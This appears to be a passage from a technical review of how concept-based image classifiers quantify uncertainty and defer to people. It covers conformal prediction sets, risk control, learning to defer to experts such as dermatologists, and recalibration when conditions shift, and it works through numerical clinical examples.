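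| Task | Possible combinations | Kept before revision | Kept after revision | Revised sets with the true combination | Outcomes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Sum, digits 0 to 4 only | 25 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 89% | 0.9 |
| Sum, few digit pairs in training | 100 | 100.0 | 12.1 | 90% | 1.6 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 100 | 46.8 | 27.9 | 84% | 0.9 |
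| Chest x-rays | 16 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 83% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 128 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 88% | 1.8 |
| RIVAL-10 photographs | 128 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 84% | 1.2 |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.1 | 53.5 | 83% | 2.3 |

Coverage stayed above 80 per cent on every task. Because the model in the first row was already right 98 per cent of the time, a permitted error rate of 10 per cent left about a tenth of its outcome sets empty, which brought the average set size below one.

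The second and third rows show how conformal sets can expose a reasoning shortcut. In the third task, the model gave its digit predictions high probability but identified both digits correctly only 13 per cent of the time. Calibrating against the true digits raised the cut-off so high that the sets included every possible digit, and a deferring system would have referred every digit to a human. Exposing the shortcut this way requires true concept labels for the calibration cases, even if training used none.

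The later drop from 100 combinations to 12 came entirely from the sums. Those 12 were all the pairs of digits that add up to an accepted sum, so the revision added no information from the picture about the digits.

The revision helps only if the outcome set excludes some outcomes. With a second type of model, based on fuzzy logic, every outcome set for the x-rays contained all five severity codes, and the average number of combinations fell only from 6.58 to 6.56.

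The RIVAL-10 task tests an incomplete rule, which cannot separate dogs from horses or cars from trucks because each pair has the same concepts in this dataset. The guaranteed coverage for the outcome falls to 62 per cent, while the measured coverage was 89 per cent. The measured figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that only 74 per cent of the outcome sets derived from the concept sets contained the true class. Each revised set is a subset of one of these derived sets, so the revised sets cannot have higher coverage. The two calculations may have treated ties between classes differently.

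A variant of CoCoCo lets the user limit the average size of the sets. It replaces the ranked scores with *e-values*, which average at most 1 for the true answer, so a high e-value is evidence against a candidate. For each concept value, the e-value is

(*n* + 1) × its score / (sum of the calibration scores + its score).

The average of several e-values also has this property, so the method can test a whole combination without splitting the permitted error. At an error rate of 10 per cent, it rejects combinations whose average e-value is 10 or more.

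Having many concepts still makes the sets larger. With 99 calibration cases, no e-value can exceed 100, so one absurd value among 20 adds at most 5 to the average. The combination therefore stays in the set if the other 19 values are ordinary.

On the chest x-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues used limits of two outcomes and five combinations. The sets averaged 1.8 outcomes and 3.6 combinations, with coverage of 91 and 89 per cent. The corresponding error rates averaged 18 and 23 per cent. Because these add together after revision, the guaranteed coverage was only about 59 per cent.

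### Rejecting inputs far from every class

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) uses distance instead of probability as the conformal score. The model learns a *prototype* for each class, a list of ones and zeros for the concepts that should be present or absent. The distance from an image to a class is the sum of the differences between the detector's estimates and the prototype. Calibration sets a maximum distance, and the prediction set includes every class within it. An image too far from all the prototypes gets an empty set, which counts as a rejection.

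The distance can also help identify which concept to ask a person about. In the paper's example with eight concepts, the nearest class is 1.4 away, and 0.5 of that comes from one concept that should be absent but has an estimate of 0.5. If the maximum distance were 1.0, the system would reject the image. If a person confirmed that the concept was absent, the distance would fall to 0.9 and the class would enter the set.

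Zhang and colleagues tested the model with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent. Their accuracy figure for the bird task must exclude the empty sets, because more than half the sets were empty. The third row of the table corrects for this.

| | Birds | Skin lesions | RIVAL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sets | 53.3% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Non-empty sets with the true class | 95.0% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| All sets with the true class | 44% | 94% | 95% |
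| Average classes in a non-empty set | 1 | 3.4 of 5 | 1 |

On birds, coverage was far below the guaranteed 95 per cent. Ordinary logistic regression on the same concept estimates also fell short, at 65 per cent, so the distance score was not the only cause. According to the paper, the model was much less accurate on the test birds than on its training birds. This kind of shortfall would occur if the calibration images were more like the training images than like the test images.

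The rejected bird images came from the normal test set, so these results do not show whether the model can tell when an image is unfamiliar. The researchers also added noise to the concept estimates, but measured only the accuracy of the single nearest class. An unfamiliar image could also produce an ordinary-looking list of concepts, and the system would then accept it because its distance would be short.

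### Bounding a chosen loss

Coverage counts a set as wrong whenever it misses the truth, but a clinic may care more about some mistakes than others. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other losses. The developer defines a loss for each case and a setting, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it rises. The loss must have a maximum, *B*, and must never increase with λ, and the most cautious setting must meet the target α. The method then chooses the smallest λ for which

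(total loss on the *n* calibration cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The extra *B* allows for the largest possible loss on the new case. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

Suppose the clinic wants its system to act on a wrong value for irregular vessels in no more than 2 per cent of all cases. The loss is 1 when the system acts wrongly and 0 when it is right or asks, and λ is the minimum confidence for acting. With 499 calibration images, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 10, so the developer chooses the lowest λ at which the system acts wrongly on nine or fewer of the images. If missing irregular vessels is ten times as serious as a false alarm, a miss can have a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1. The same limit would then allow, for example, six misses and 30 false alarms.

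*Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) uses a one-sided loss of this kind for radiotherapy checks. A case counts as an error only if the lower end of the predicted range is above the pass mark of 95 and the true value is below 95. The loss does not count unnecessary checks of good treatment plans, so the developer has to track that workload separately.

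The loss can also cover a whole list of concepts without dividing the error limit among them. If the loss is the share of 20 concepts on which the system acts wrongly, a limit of 5 per cent with 99 calibration images permits 80 mistakes among 1,980 concept values. This guarantee is much weaker than joint coverage because it allows an average of one wrong concept per image, which could spoil every decision that depends on all 20.

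The standard method assumes the same maximum loss at every setting, which can make it more cautious than necessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the maximum loss may be much smaller at cautious settings, and uses this to improve the choice of λ while keeping the guarantee.

Two of the losses a clinic would most like to limit can break the rule that more caution never increases the loss. One is the error rate among the cases the system decides. If it decides 100 cases and gets five wrong, raising the threshold might defer 20 correct cases and no wrong ones, which increases the error rate from 5 to 6.25 per cent. The other is the error in the final decision when people correct only some of the concepts. Verghese and colleagues found that partial corrections often increase this error, so asking people more questions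 can make the decision worse. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for losses that can rise as well as fall. Its applications include image classifiers that abstain and a correction of recidivism predictions across overlapping race and sex groups.

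## Allowing for human error: learning to defer

A low confidence score or a conformal set with two values indicates that the model is unsure, but not that a person would do better. *Learning to defer* trains a system to hand over the cases that a person is more likely than the model to get right, after allowing for a penalty for each deferral.

### When a person would do better

Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a request to a person as a loss of *c*. If the system decides by itself, its expected loss is 1 − P(model right). If it asks, the expected loss is 1 − P(person right) + *c*. Asking is better when the second figure is smaller, which means when

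P(person right) − *c* > P(model right).

Both probabilities refer to the case at hand. The table applies the rule to two cases with a cost of 0.1.

| Model right | Person right | Person right minus cost | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Keep |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Defer |

A system that assumed people never make mistakes would defer whenever its confidence was below 90 per cent, so it would hand over both cases. In the first case, the clinic would pay for a dermatologist's time and raise the chance of error from 15 to 20 per cent.

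Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* and proved that its rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold if the person is equally accurate on every case. For example, with a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, the system defers when its confidence is below 70 per cent. Learning to defer is therefore useful when the person's accuracy varies from case to case. The paper gives the example of melanomas without pigment, which are hard for a model to identify and may be even harder for a doctor. The model should then decide even when its confidence is low. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

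The person may also have information that the model lacks, for instance from touching the lesion or reading the patient's history. The system's estimate of P(person right) is therefore an average over what she might know about cases that look like this one.

### An extra class called "defer"

One way to apply the rule is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the person's strengths. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the person is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only separate the two answers with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, it fits neither group well because no single line suits both. Training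 it together with the deferral rule means it can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one.

Their method gives the classifier one more option, "defer", alongside the possible answers. The network divides a total of 1 among all the options, and the system takes the option with the largest share. Each training case consists of an input, the true answer and the person's answer. The loss for a case is

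−log(share of the true answer) − *r* × log(share of "defer"),

where *r* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes up the share of the true answer. The second pushes up the share of "defer", but only on cases the person got right.

The developer wants to minimise the number of mistakes the whole system makes. That number is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the network usually leaves it the same and gives no indication of which way to adjust the network. The developer can instead minimise a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the loss it replaces.

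The two earlier cases show why this surrogate is consistent. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is lowest when each share equals the matching probability divided by 1 + P(person right). In the first case, the probabilities are 0.85 for the likelier answer, 0.15 for the other and 0.80 for the person being right. Dividing by 1.80 gives shares of 0.47, 0.08 and 0.44, so the system keeps the case. In the second case, dividing 0.55, 0.45 and 0.75 by 1.75 gives 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43, so the system defers. Dividing all three probabilities by the same number does not change which is largest, so the system follows the rule for a cost of zero.

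Mozannar and Sontag account for costs by weighting each option by the difference between the highest cost and its own. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as β, plus α if the person is wrong. A clinic could use α to weight human mistakes and β to penalize each request for human input.

Consistency is a guarantee about a model that can represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) defines a further property for limited models, *realizable consistency*. If the chosen model classes contain a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no mistakes, minimising the surrogate loss must find such a pair.

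A consistent loss also doesn't ensure calibrated estimates of the person's accuracy. With the loss above, a "defer" share of *s* implies that the person is right with probability *s*/(1 − *s*). A trained network can output a share of 0.6, which implies a probability of 1.5. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes an alternative consistent loss by Verma and Nalisnick that treats each option as a separate yes-or-no problem.

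Mozannar and Sontag add an optional setting that gives less weight to cases the person gets right, so the classifier learns mainly from the others. This would be a problem for the clinic when the dermatologist is away, because the model has learned least about the cases it used to defer to her.

### Deferring concepts and decisions

Pugnana and colleagues add the option to defer to every part of a concept bottleneck model. In a skin-lesion model, the detector for irregular vessels could output "present", "absent" or "defer", and the outcome predictor could output a diagnosis or "defer". A person's answers replace the deferred concepts before the outcome predictor runs, and the predictor may still defer the final decision. The loss adds up the mistakes on all concepts and the outcome, plus a penalty λ for each deferral.

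Besides independent training, the consistency guarantee requires that the concept detectors share no trainable parameters. To meet this condition without training a large network for every concept, Pugnana and colleagues train one image encoder, freeze it, and fit a separate small detector for each concept on its output.

They tested the system on CIFAR-10H, which adds real people's labels, including their mistakes, to 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Nobody had recorded human answers about the 16 concepts, so the simulated person always got those right. The preprint's captions reverse these roles, but its description of the data is clear. The table gives the preprint's results with the cost set to zero.

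| System | What it can defer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Concepts and class | 98.4% |
| End-to-end network | Class | 94.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | Class | 91.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | Concepts | 90.7% |

People's answers about concepts seem to have corrected the detector, and their answers about the class seem to have filled a gap in the concept list. The 16 concepts cannot distinguish deer from cats. A system with perfect concept values that recognised the other eight classes and guessed between these two would score 90 per cent, close to the result in the last row. The full system deferred the class on 18 per cent of images, and deer and cats make up about 20 per cent.

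These are best-case figures for concept questions. If human answers carry no penalty and are always right, the model gains nothing under the deferral rule by predicting any concept itself. How often the models defer depends heavily on λ, although the abstract of the NeurIPS version describes them as "deferring only when needed". On an artificial dataset with perfect experts, the system handed over every final decision when λ was below 0.05. At 0.15 it made 83 per cent of them itself, compared with 55 per cent for an end-to-end network that could defer. That comparison leaves out the questions about concepts, which also take a person's time. On CIFAR-10H, raising λ to 0.5 lowered the full system's accuracy to 82.9 per cent, below the end-to-end network's 87.8 per cent.

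In the bird experiment, by contrast, the simulated person always knew the species but made mistakes about the 112 concepts, based on how sure the original annotators had been. With λ at 0.05 or less, the system deferred nearly every species decision and was almost always right. As λ rose from 0.10 to 0.50, it made 75 to 89 per cent of these decisions itself, and deferring concepts brought no gain over deferring the species alone. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent.

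Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to people who may get them wrong has no advantage. Their set-up also favoured asking about the species over asking about concepts, since both carried the same penalty and the answer about the species was always right. In a clinic, checking one feature should take less work than making a diagnosis, and they acknowledge that equal penalties may be unrealistic. The loss also counts every concept mistake equally, even if the outcome hardly depends on that concept.

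In one example, with λ at 0.1, the system deferred only five of 112 concepts for a photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow whose underparts were partly hidden by grass. The simulated person got some of the five wrong, but the answers still corrected the predicted species. Correct values for all 112 concepts would have made the model more confident, but would have required 107 more questions. The bird's back was barely visible, however, so a real person might have had little more information than the model.

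### Treating an answer as evidence

An ordinary intervention sets a concept to 0 or 1, which is too strong if the person may be wrong. A better method combines her answer with the detector's estimate. In the earlier two-concept example, the detector gave *c*₂ a probability of 0.85. The outcome probability would be 0.92 with *c*₂ present and 0.06 with it absent, and the system answers only when the outcome probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1. Suppose the person is right about *c*₂ 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is present, and her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

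| Her answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of *c*₂ afterwards | Outcome probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 78% | 0.98 | 0.90 | Answer "yes" |
| Absent | 22% | 0.39 | 0.39 | Abstain |

The unrounded outcome probability in the first row is 0.903, just high enough for the system to answer. In the second row, an ordinary intervention would set *c*₂ to 0, lower the outcome probability to 0.06 and produce a confident "no". But the detector and the person disagree, so the system needs a second opinion or another picture.

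The same calculation corrects the gain rule that Joren and colleagues use to choose questions. The gain from asking about *c*₂ falls from 0.094 with a person who never errs to 0.045 with this person, so a concept that affects the outcome less but gets a more reliable answer could be asked about first. The calculation is wrong if the same cause misleads both the detector and the person. For example, if glare makes irregular vessels look smooth, her answer of "absent" adds much less evidence than the calculation implies.

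In *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a small network uses the estimated concepts to choose whether the model, the person or both make the final decision. If it chooses both, another network combines the model's prediction with the person's label. The person labels the whole case, not individual concepts, although users can also edit the concepts.

Combining a model's answer with a person's can be more accurate than using either alone when there are many possible answers. Suppose the model has narrowed a bird down to two species, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The person names the right species 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 199 at random. If she names one of the model's two species, she is almost certainly right. If she names any other, she is wrong, and the model picks one of its two instead. Together they are right about 85 per cent of the time.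 On a yes-or-no question, if the person is equally reliable on both answers, the combined answer is no more accurate than the better of the two sources, though its probability is more informative.

He and colleagues tested DeCoDe on birds, skin lesions and faces, with simulated experts whose labels were wrong in 10 to 50 per cent of cases. If such errors fall at random, the expert has no particular strengths for the model to learn, and an ordinary confidence threshold is enough to decide whether to trust the model or the expert. The experiments are therefore better evidence about combining answers than about learning when a particular person is reliable. On faces, the model estimated 91 per cent of the concepts correctly but put only 35 per cent of the images in the right class. This is unsurprising, because six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations and the task has 256 classes. In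 the face experiments, only DeCoDe kept improving as it consulted the expert more often, while the other methods levelled off or got worse.

DeCoDe's training labels for choosing between the three modes are crude. The label is the model if the model was right, the person if only the person was right, and both if neither was right. In the bird example, the label would be the person alone whenever she was right and the model had picked the wrong one of its two species, even though combining their answers is the better policy. DeCoDe also passes unlabelled image information to the outcome, so the warnings about bypasses apply to it.

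### When the person is unsure

A forced yes-or-no answer hides whether the person is certain or guessing. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) built an interface that lets people select the plausible values of a concept and drag bars to show how likely each one is. The 89 participants, recruited online, each described two birds using 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape, for a total of 4,984 graded answers.

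Most participants were reasonably calibrated, although many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple inflated their scores. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people gave unlikely values too little probability and likely values too much. Their most common answers were 0 and 100, and Collins and colleagues suggest that people round to save effort. The researchers judged calibration against each species' usual labels, so some apparent errors were accurate descriptions of an unusual picture.

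People's errors followed a pattern, so a developer could recalibrate their answers as well as the detector's. If a dermatologist is right in only 85 per cent of the cases she marks as certain, the system can enter 0.85 instead of 1. Collins and colleagues propose finding ways to do this from only a few answers per person.

Asking for confidence in words creates another problem. The original bird annotators could choose only "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the model's accuracy after correction depended, sometimes dramatically, on the number the researchers assigned to "probably". The labels also didn't show which alternatives an annotator was considering. Someone who answers "probably" for a dagger-shaped bill may be hesitating between two shapes but certain it is none of the others. Spreading the doubt over every shape made corrections much less useful.

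Models trained only on zeros and ones also handled graded answers badly. In simulations with handwritten digits and chest x-rays, even a little uncertainty made the corrections much less effective. Training on graded concept labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. Some corrections based on the 89 participants' real answers changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others did the reverse.

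These experiments fed each probability directly into the outcome predictor. A conceptual safeguard avoids part of the difficulty because it averages over combinations of zeros and ones, and can use a dermatologist's answer of 70 per cent as a weight in that average.

Collins and colleagues also warn that the concepts that are hard for a model may be the same ones that are hard for people. If part of a bird is hidden, for example, even an expert may be unable to label it. Before a clinic sends a model's most uncertain concepts to staff, it should measure how accurate the staff are on those images, because their average accuracy on all images is likely to overstate it.

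### Learning how a particular person errs

Learning to defer requires the true label and a person's answer for the same cases, and few datasets contain both. When a system defers on concepts, it needs both for every concept on which it may defer. Pugnana and colleagues simulated the human answers about concepts in all three of their experiments.

Existing medical records may not be suitable training data. If the recorded diagnosis is the dermatologist's own, it always matches her answer, and the system learns that she never makes mistakes. The correct diagnosis has to come from another source, such as a biopsy or a panel of other experts. Records of people freely editing a model's concepts are also poor training data. In their dermatology study, Furby and colleagues describe users testing how sensitive the model was to each concept. Only about half of the clinicians' edits corrected errors,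 and the rest adjusted features.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate noise in the labels used to train concept detectors lowers accuracy and makes later corrections less effective.

Some methods need fewer human answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a small set of an expert's answers to generate artificial ones for the remaining cases. On three datasets with simulated experts, 50 answers per expert closed most of the gap to a system trained on complete answers, provided the 50 were high quality. If each of 112 bird concepts needed 50 answers, one person would have to give 5,600.

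Fifty answers are also too few to check the result. If a person is right on 75 per cent of 50 similar cases, the margin of error is about 12 points. In the second case at the start of this section, deferral was worthwhile only if she was right more than 65 per cent of the time, which 50 answers could not establish.

Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This makes the data easier to collect, but a system trained on pooled answers can't learn that one dermatologist is unusually good at judging vessels. If a clinic instead trains the system on one person's answers, it will still be fitted to her habits after she leaves and a colleague with different habits takes over.

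Even one person's accuracy can change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A system that assumed a radiologist's accuracy was constant would defer too little at the start of the morning and too much at the end.

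Mou and colleagues therefore based the deferral decision on how far the person is into a session and whether her recent answers were right. They tested this on photographs, using the accuracy curves of three annotators whose performance had changed during their sessions. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar (0.8 to 3.8 points), although with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

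They also simulated a tiring radiologist who answered questions about 14 separate findings on chest x-rays, which is close to deferring concepts to a person. The average ROC-AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but they had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) likewise trains with a simulated person whose error rate changes with fatigue.

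In the photograph test, most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback on the person's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, because nothing else revealed the change. New cameras or patients can also make the learned rule less reliable, since it depends on old estimates of both the person's accuracy and the model's.

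A system learns whether a person was right only on the cases it sends her. If it stops deferring because she is tired, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. They also warn that an employer could use a record of each person's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using the record only to decide when to defer.

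## Keeping the signal valid when conditions change

Calibrated probabilities, conformal cut-offs and learned deferral rules all come from past labelled cases. If a clinic's photographs or patients change, its system may make many more mistakes without deferring to a human any more often. The remedies differ mainly in how much a developer must know about the new conditions.

### How a 90 per cent guarantee lapses

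Suppose a clinic calibrates its conformal sets for irregular vessels on 1,000 photographs, 900 taken by staff and 100 taken by patients at home with their phones. Blur in the phone photographs often makes irregular vessels look smooth, so the detector is more often confidently wrong on these photographs. A cut-off covers a photograph if the resulting set contains the true value, and the table shows how many photographs each cut-off covers.

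| Cut-off | Clinic photographs covered (of 900) | Phone photographs covered (of 100) | Coverage if 10% are from phones | Coverage if 50% are from phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 847 | 54 | 90.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.85 | 880 | 75 | 95.5% | 86.4% |
| 0.92 | 891 | 82 | 97.3% | 90.5% |

The clinic wants 90 per cent coverage and therefore chooses a cut-off of 0.70. Later it encourages patients to send pictures instead of coming in, and half its photographs now come from phones. Coverage falls to 74 per cent, although the detector and the difficulty of each kind of photograph have not changed. Because the cut-off is above 0.5, no set is empty, so every miss is a single wrong value on which the system acts. The system now acts on a wrong value in 26 of every 100 cases instead of 10.

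Coverage can also rise above its target when easy groups become more common, as Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. The system then asks more questions than it needs to.

### Reweighting the old labels

In this example the old labels are still correct, but the calibration sample contains too few phone photographs. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects the proportions by weighting each calibration image. The weight is the frequency of images of its kind in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the covered images have at least 90 per cent of the total weight, including the new image's own weight in the total.

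Each phone photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clinic photograph gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The calibration images then have a total weight of 1,000. A new phone photograph raises the total to 1,005, so the covered images must weigh at least 904.5. At a cut-off of 0.70 they weigh only 741. At 0.92 they weigh 905, with 495 from clinic photographs and 410 from phone photographs. The cut-off therefore rises to 0.92, and the system asks whenever the probability of irregular vessels is between 8 and 92 per cent, instead of between 30 and 70.

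The restored 90 per cent coverage is an average over clinic photographs, where the new cut-off covers 99 per cent, and phone photographs, where it covers 82 per cent. Calibrating the two kinds separately would give 90 per cent for both.

Unequal weights also make the old sample less informative. A common approximation for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 360 images here instead of 1,000. If only two of the 1,000 calibration images had come from phones, each would have a weight of 250. A new phone photograph would then account for a fifth of the total weight, so no cut-off could reach 90 per cent and the system would ask about every phone photograph, which is inconvenient but safe. If the calibration sample had no phone photographs, the ratio would be undefined.

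The method requires the ratio of new to old frequencies, which is easy to calculate for phones but hard to estimate for differences spread over thousands of pixels. Wang and colleagues note that a developer must either know both distributions or have a separate sample from the new setting. The sample needs no concept labels. The method also requires the relation between images and concepts to stay the same. Weighting cannot correct the old labels for a hospital that applies the word "irregular" more strictly.

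### Unknown mixtures of known groups

Often a developer knows which groups exist, such as cameras or clinics, but not how common each will be. Wang and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate which group a new image belongs to. If λ_k is the estimated probability of group *k*, *n_k* the number of calibration images from that group and *m_k*(*q*) the number of them scoring at most *q*, the cut-off is the lowest *q* for which

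Σ_k λ_k × *m_k*(*q*) / (*n_k* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If a picture certainly came from a phone, the sum includes only phone photographs, and the cut-off must cover 91 of the 100. If it clearly came from a clinic, the cut-off must cover 811 of the 900 clinic photographs. The system therefore defers to a human more often on phone pictures and less often on clinic pictures than it would with one cut-off for both.

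The guarantee holds if the group probabilities are calibrated within every possible mixture. A second version averages the group probabilities over a batch of new images and uses one cut-off for the batch. It requires only that the average probabilities be right in each mixture, which is easier to achieve. A third version uses no group labels. It keeps the calibration images most similar to the new one and gives more weight to the closest matches. This version has no comparable proof.

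Wang and colleagues tested all three on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They formed 26 groups of three classes each and drew 100 test mixtures, most of them dominated by a few groups. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target of 95 per cent coverage in many mixtures. The two versions with group labels reached the target in all 100, and the version without labels reached it in most. A simpler safeguard, which uses the hardest group's cut-off for every image, also reached the target in every mixture, but its coverage was far above 95 per cent, which would mean many needless questions in a deferring system.

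The test mixtures contained only groups that were also in the calibration data. A camera unlike any in the calibration sample belongs to none of those groups, but the classifier still assigns it probabilities across them that add up to 100 per cent.

### Adding fresh labels

A small labelled sample from the new setting removes the need to assume anything about how conditions changed. Recalibrating on this sample makes the model's uncertainty estimates right on average, but may leave them wrong for some kinds of case. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses half the sample to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the original model is right about a given case. Its inputs can include the original model's confidence and the new case's distance from the training data. The other half of the sample is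 used to set the cut-offs.

The audit model can be used in two ways. The first is to replace the detector's probabilities. If the detector outputs "present" and the audit model estimates a 70 per cent chance that this is right, "present" gets 0.7 and "absent" 0.3, however confident the detector was. The second is to keep the detector's scores but let the cut-off depend on predicted reliability, so that cases where the detector is probably wrong get larger sets.

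The table gives results for an artificial task with two possible answers, 2,000 fresh labels and a 90 per cent target. The researchers made the labels less predictable for a tenth of the cases. "Hard" cases are those on which the original model is right at most half the time.

| Method | Coverage, all cases | Coverage, hard cases | Answers per set, hard | Answers per set, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
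| Recalibrate the old model | 90% | 34% | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| Retrain the model | 90% | 67% | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Audited probabilities | 90% | 78% | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| Cut-offs by predicted reliability | 92% | 95% | 1.95 | 1.05 |

With reliability-based cut-offs, about 95 per cent of the hard cases got a set containing both answers. This is poor performance for a classifier, but a deferring system needs it to identify the cases it should pass to a human.

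Reliability-based cut-offs covered fewer hard cases when fewer labels were available. In a similar task with five classes, they covered 74 per cent of hard cases with 200 fresh labels and 90 per cent with 1,000, while recalibration alone stayed near 45 per cent. Retraining on 200 labels covered 81 per cent, but it kept an average of about 3.8 of the five classes as possible answers for both hard and easy cases, so it would have asked a person about nearly every case.

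Zhou and colleagues also used tissue images that a model checks for tumours. A tenth of the images came from a hospital that had supplied no training images. All methods reached 90 per cent coverage overall. The audited sets improved coverage where the model was unreliable, and they were not much larger on average.

Audited probabilities guarantee only average coverage. Reliability-based cut-offs also guarantee coverage within each predicted group, but a case may be in the wrong group. The possible shortfall for the truly unreliable cases is

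(1 + α) × share of all cases in the wrong group / share of cases that are unreliable.

If α is 10 per cent, a fifth of cases are unreliable, and the audit model misplaces 2 per cent of all cases, coverage falls at most 11 points short of the 90 per cent target, so it is at least 79 per cent.

These guarantees also require the fresh labels to be a random sample of the new cases. If a clinic's only fresh labels are its dermatologists' answers to the system's questions, they cover only the cases where the system was uncertain.

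### Adjusting the cut-off from feedback

Labels from one month may be out of date by the next. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, updates the permitted error rate after every case, so it needs to learn the true value every time. If *m* is 1 when the set missed the true value and 0 when it contained it, then with a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05

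next working rate = current working rate + 0.05 × (0.1 − *m*).

A miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

After three misses in a row, the working rate falls from 0.1 to 0.055, 0.01 and then −0.035. At zero or below, the set contains every possible value, so a miss is impossible, and the system defers to a human on the next eight cases while the rate climbs back above zero. The number of misses in the first *T* cases therefore cannot exceed 0.1*T* + 2.9, which allows at most 12 misses in the first 100 cases and 102 in the first 1,000. This limit holds for any kind of shift, even one that an adversary designs.

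The bound applies to the whole sequence of cases and guarantees little about any one of them, so the system could be far too cautious in the morning and too confident in the afternoon. The method also corrects error rates that are below the target as well as those above it. With a detector that is 98 per cent accurate, a 10 per cent error target therefore produces empty sets, and the developer should choose a lower target.

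### The mistakes that produce no feedback

Deferral limits the feedback this method needs, because a clinic learns the true value of a concept mainly when its system is in doubt and asks a person. Suppose the system asks a person about 300 of 1,000 images each week and is wrong about 2 per cent of the other 700. A new camera then raises that error rate to 20 per cent, without changing the number of questions or the answers people give. The system now records 140 wrong values a week instead of 14, but the clinic's records don't show the increase.

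Adaptive conformal inference can make this worse. A set with both values always contains the true one, so the method counts every answer about such a set as a hit and raises its working error rate. If it updates only on these answers, the cut-off keeps falling towards 0.5, and the system asks less and less often, however many confident mistakes it makes.

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) deals with a related gap in the records, which show the result of the action someone took but not the results of the alternatives. The paper separately covers situations where experts always choose the same action for a given kind of case, because the records then contain no evidence about other actions. A system that never refers its confident cases to a human creates the same gap.

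The most direct remedy is to audit a random share of those cases. Checking 5 per cent of the 700 confident images takes 35 extra questions a week, about 12 per cent more than the 300 the system already asks. The clinic could investigate whenever four or more of the 35 are wrong. At the old error rate of 2 per cent, this threshold would cause a false alarm in about one week in 200. If the error rate jumped to 20 per cent, the audit would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting it in the first week.

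Small changes take much longer to find. A rise from 2 to 5 per cent would trigger the same rule in only about one week in ten. Showing that the error rate is below about 1 per cent takes 300 checks without a mistake, which takes almost nine weeks to collect. If each of 20 concepts needs its own audit, the work multiplies, although a person who has opened an image can answer several questions about it.

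The clinic can audit some kinds of cases more often than others. It could check one in five phone photographs on which the model is confident and one in 50 clinic photographs, then count each mistake in the first group five times and each mistake in the second 50 times when estimating the total. This works as long as every case has a known chance of selection above zero. Auditing only low-confidence cases would miss the confident mistakes that the audit is meant to find.

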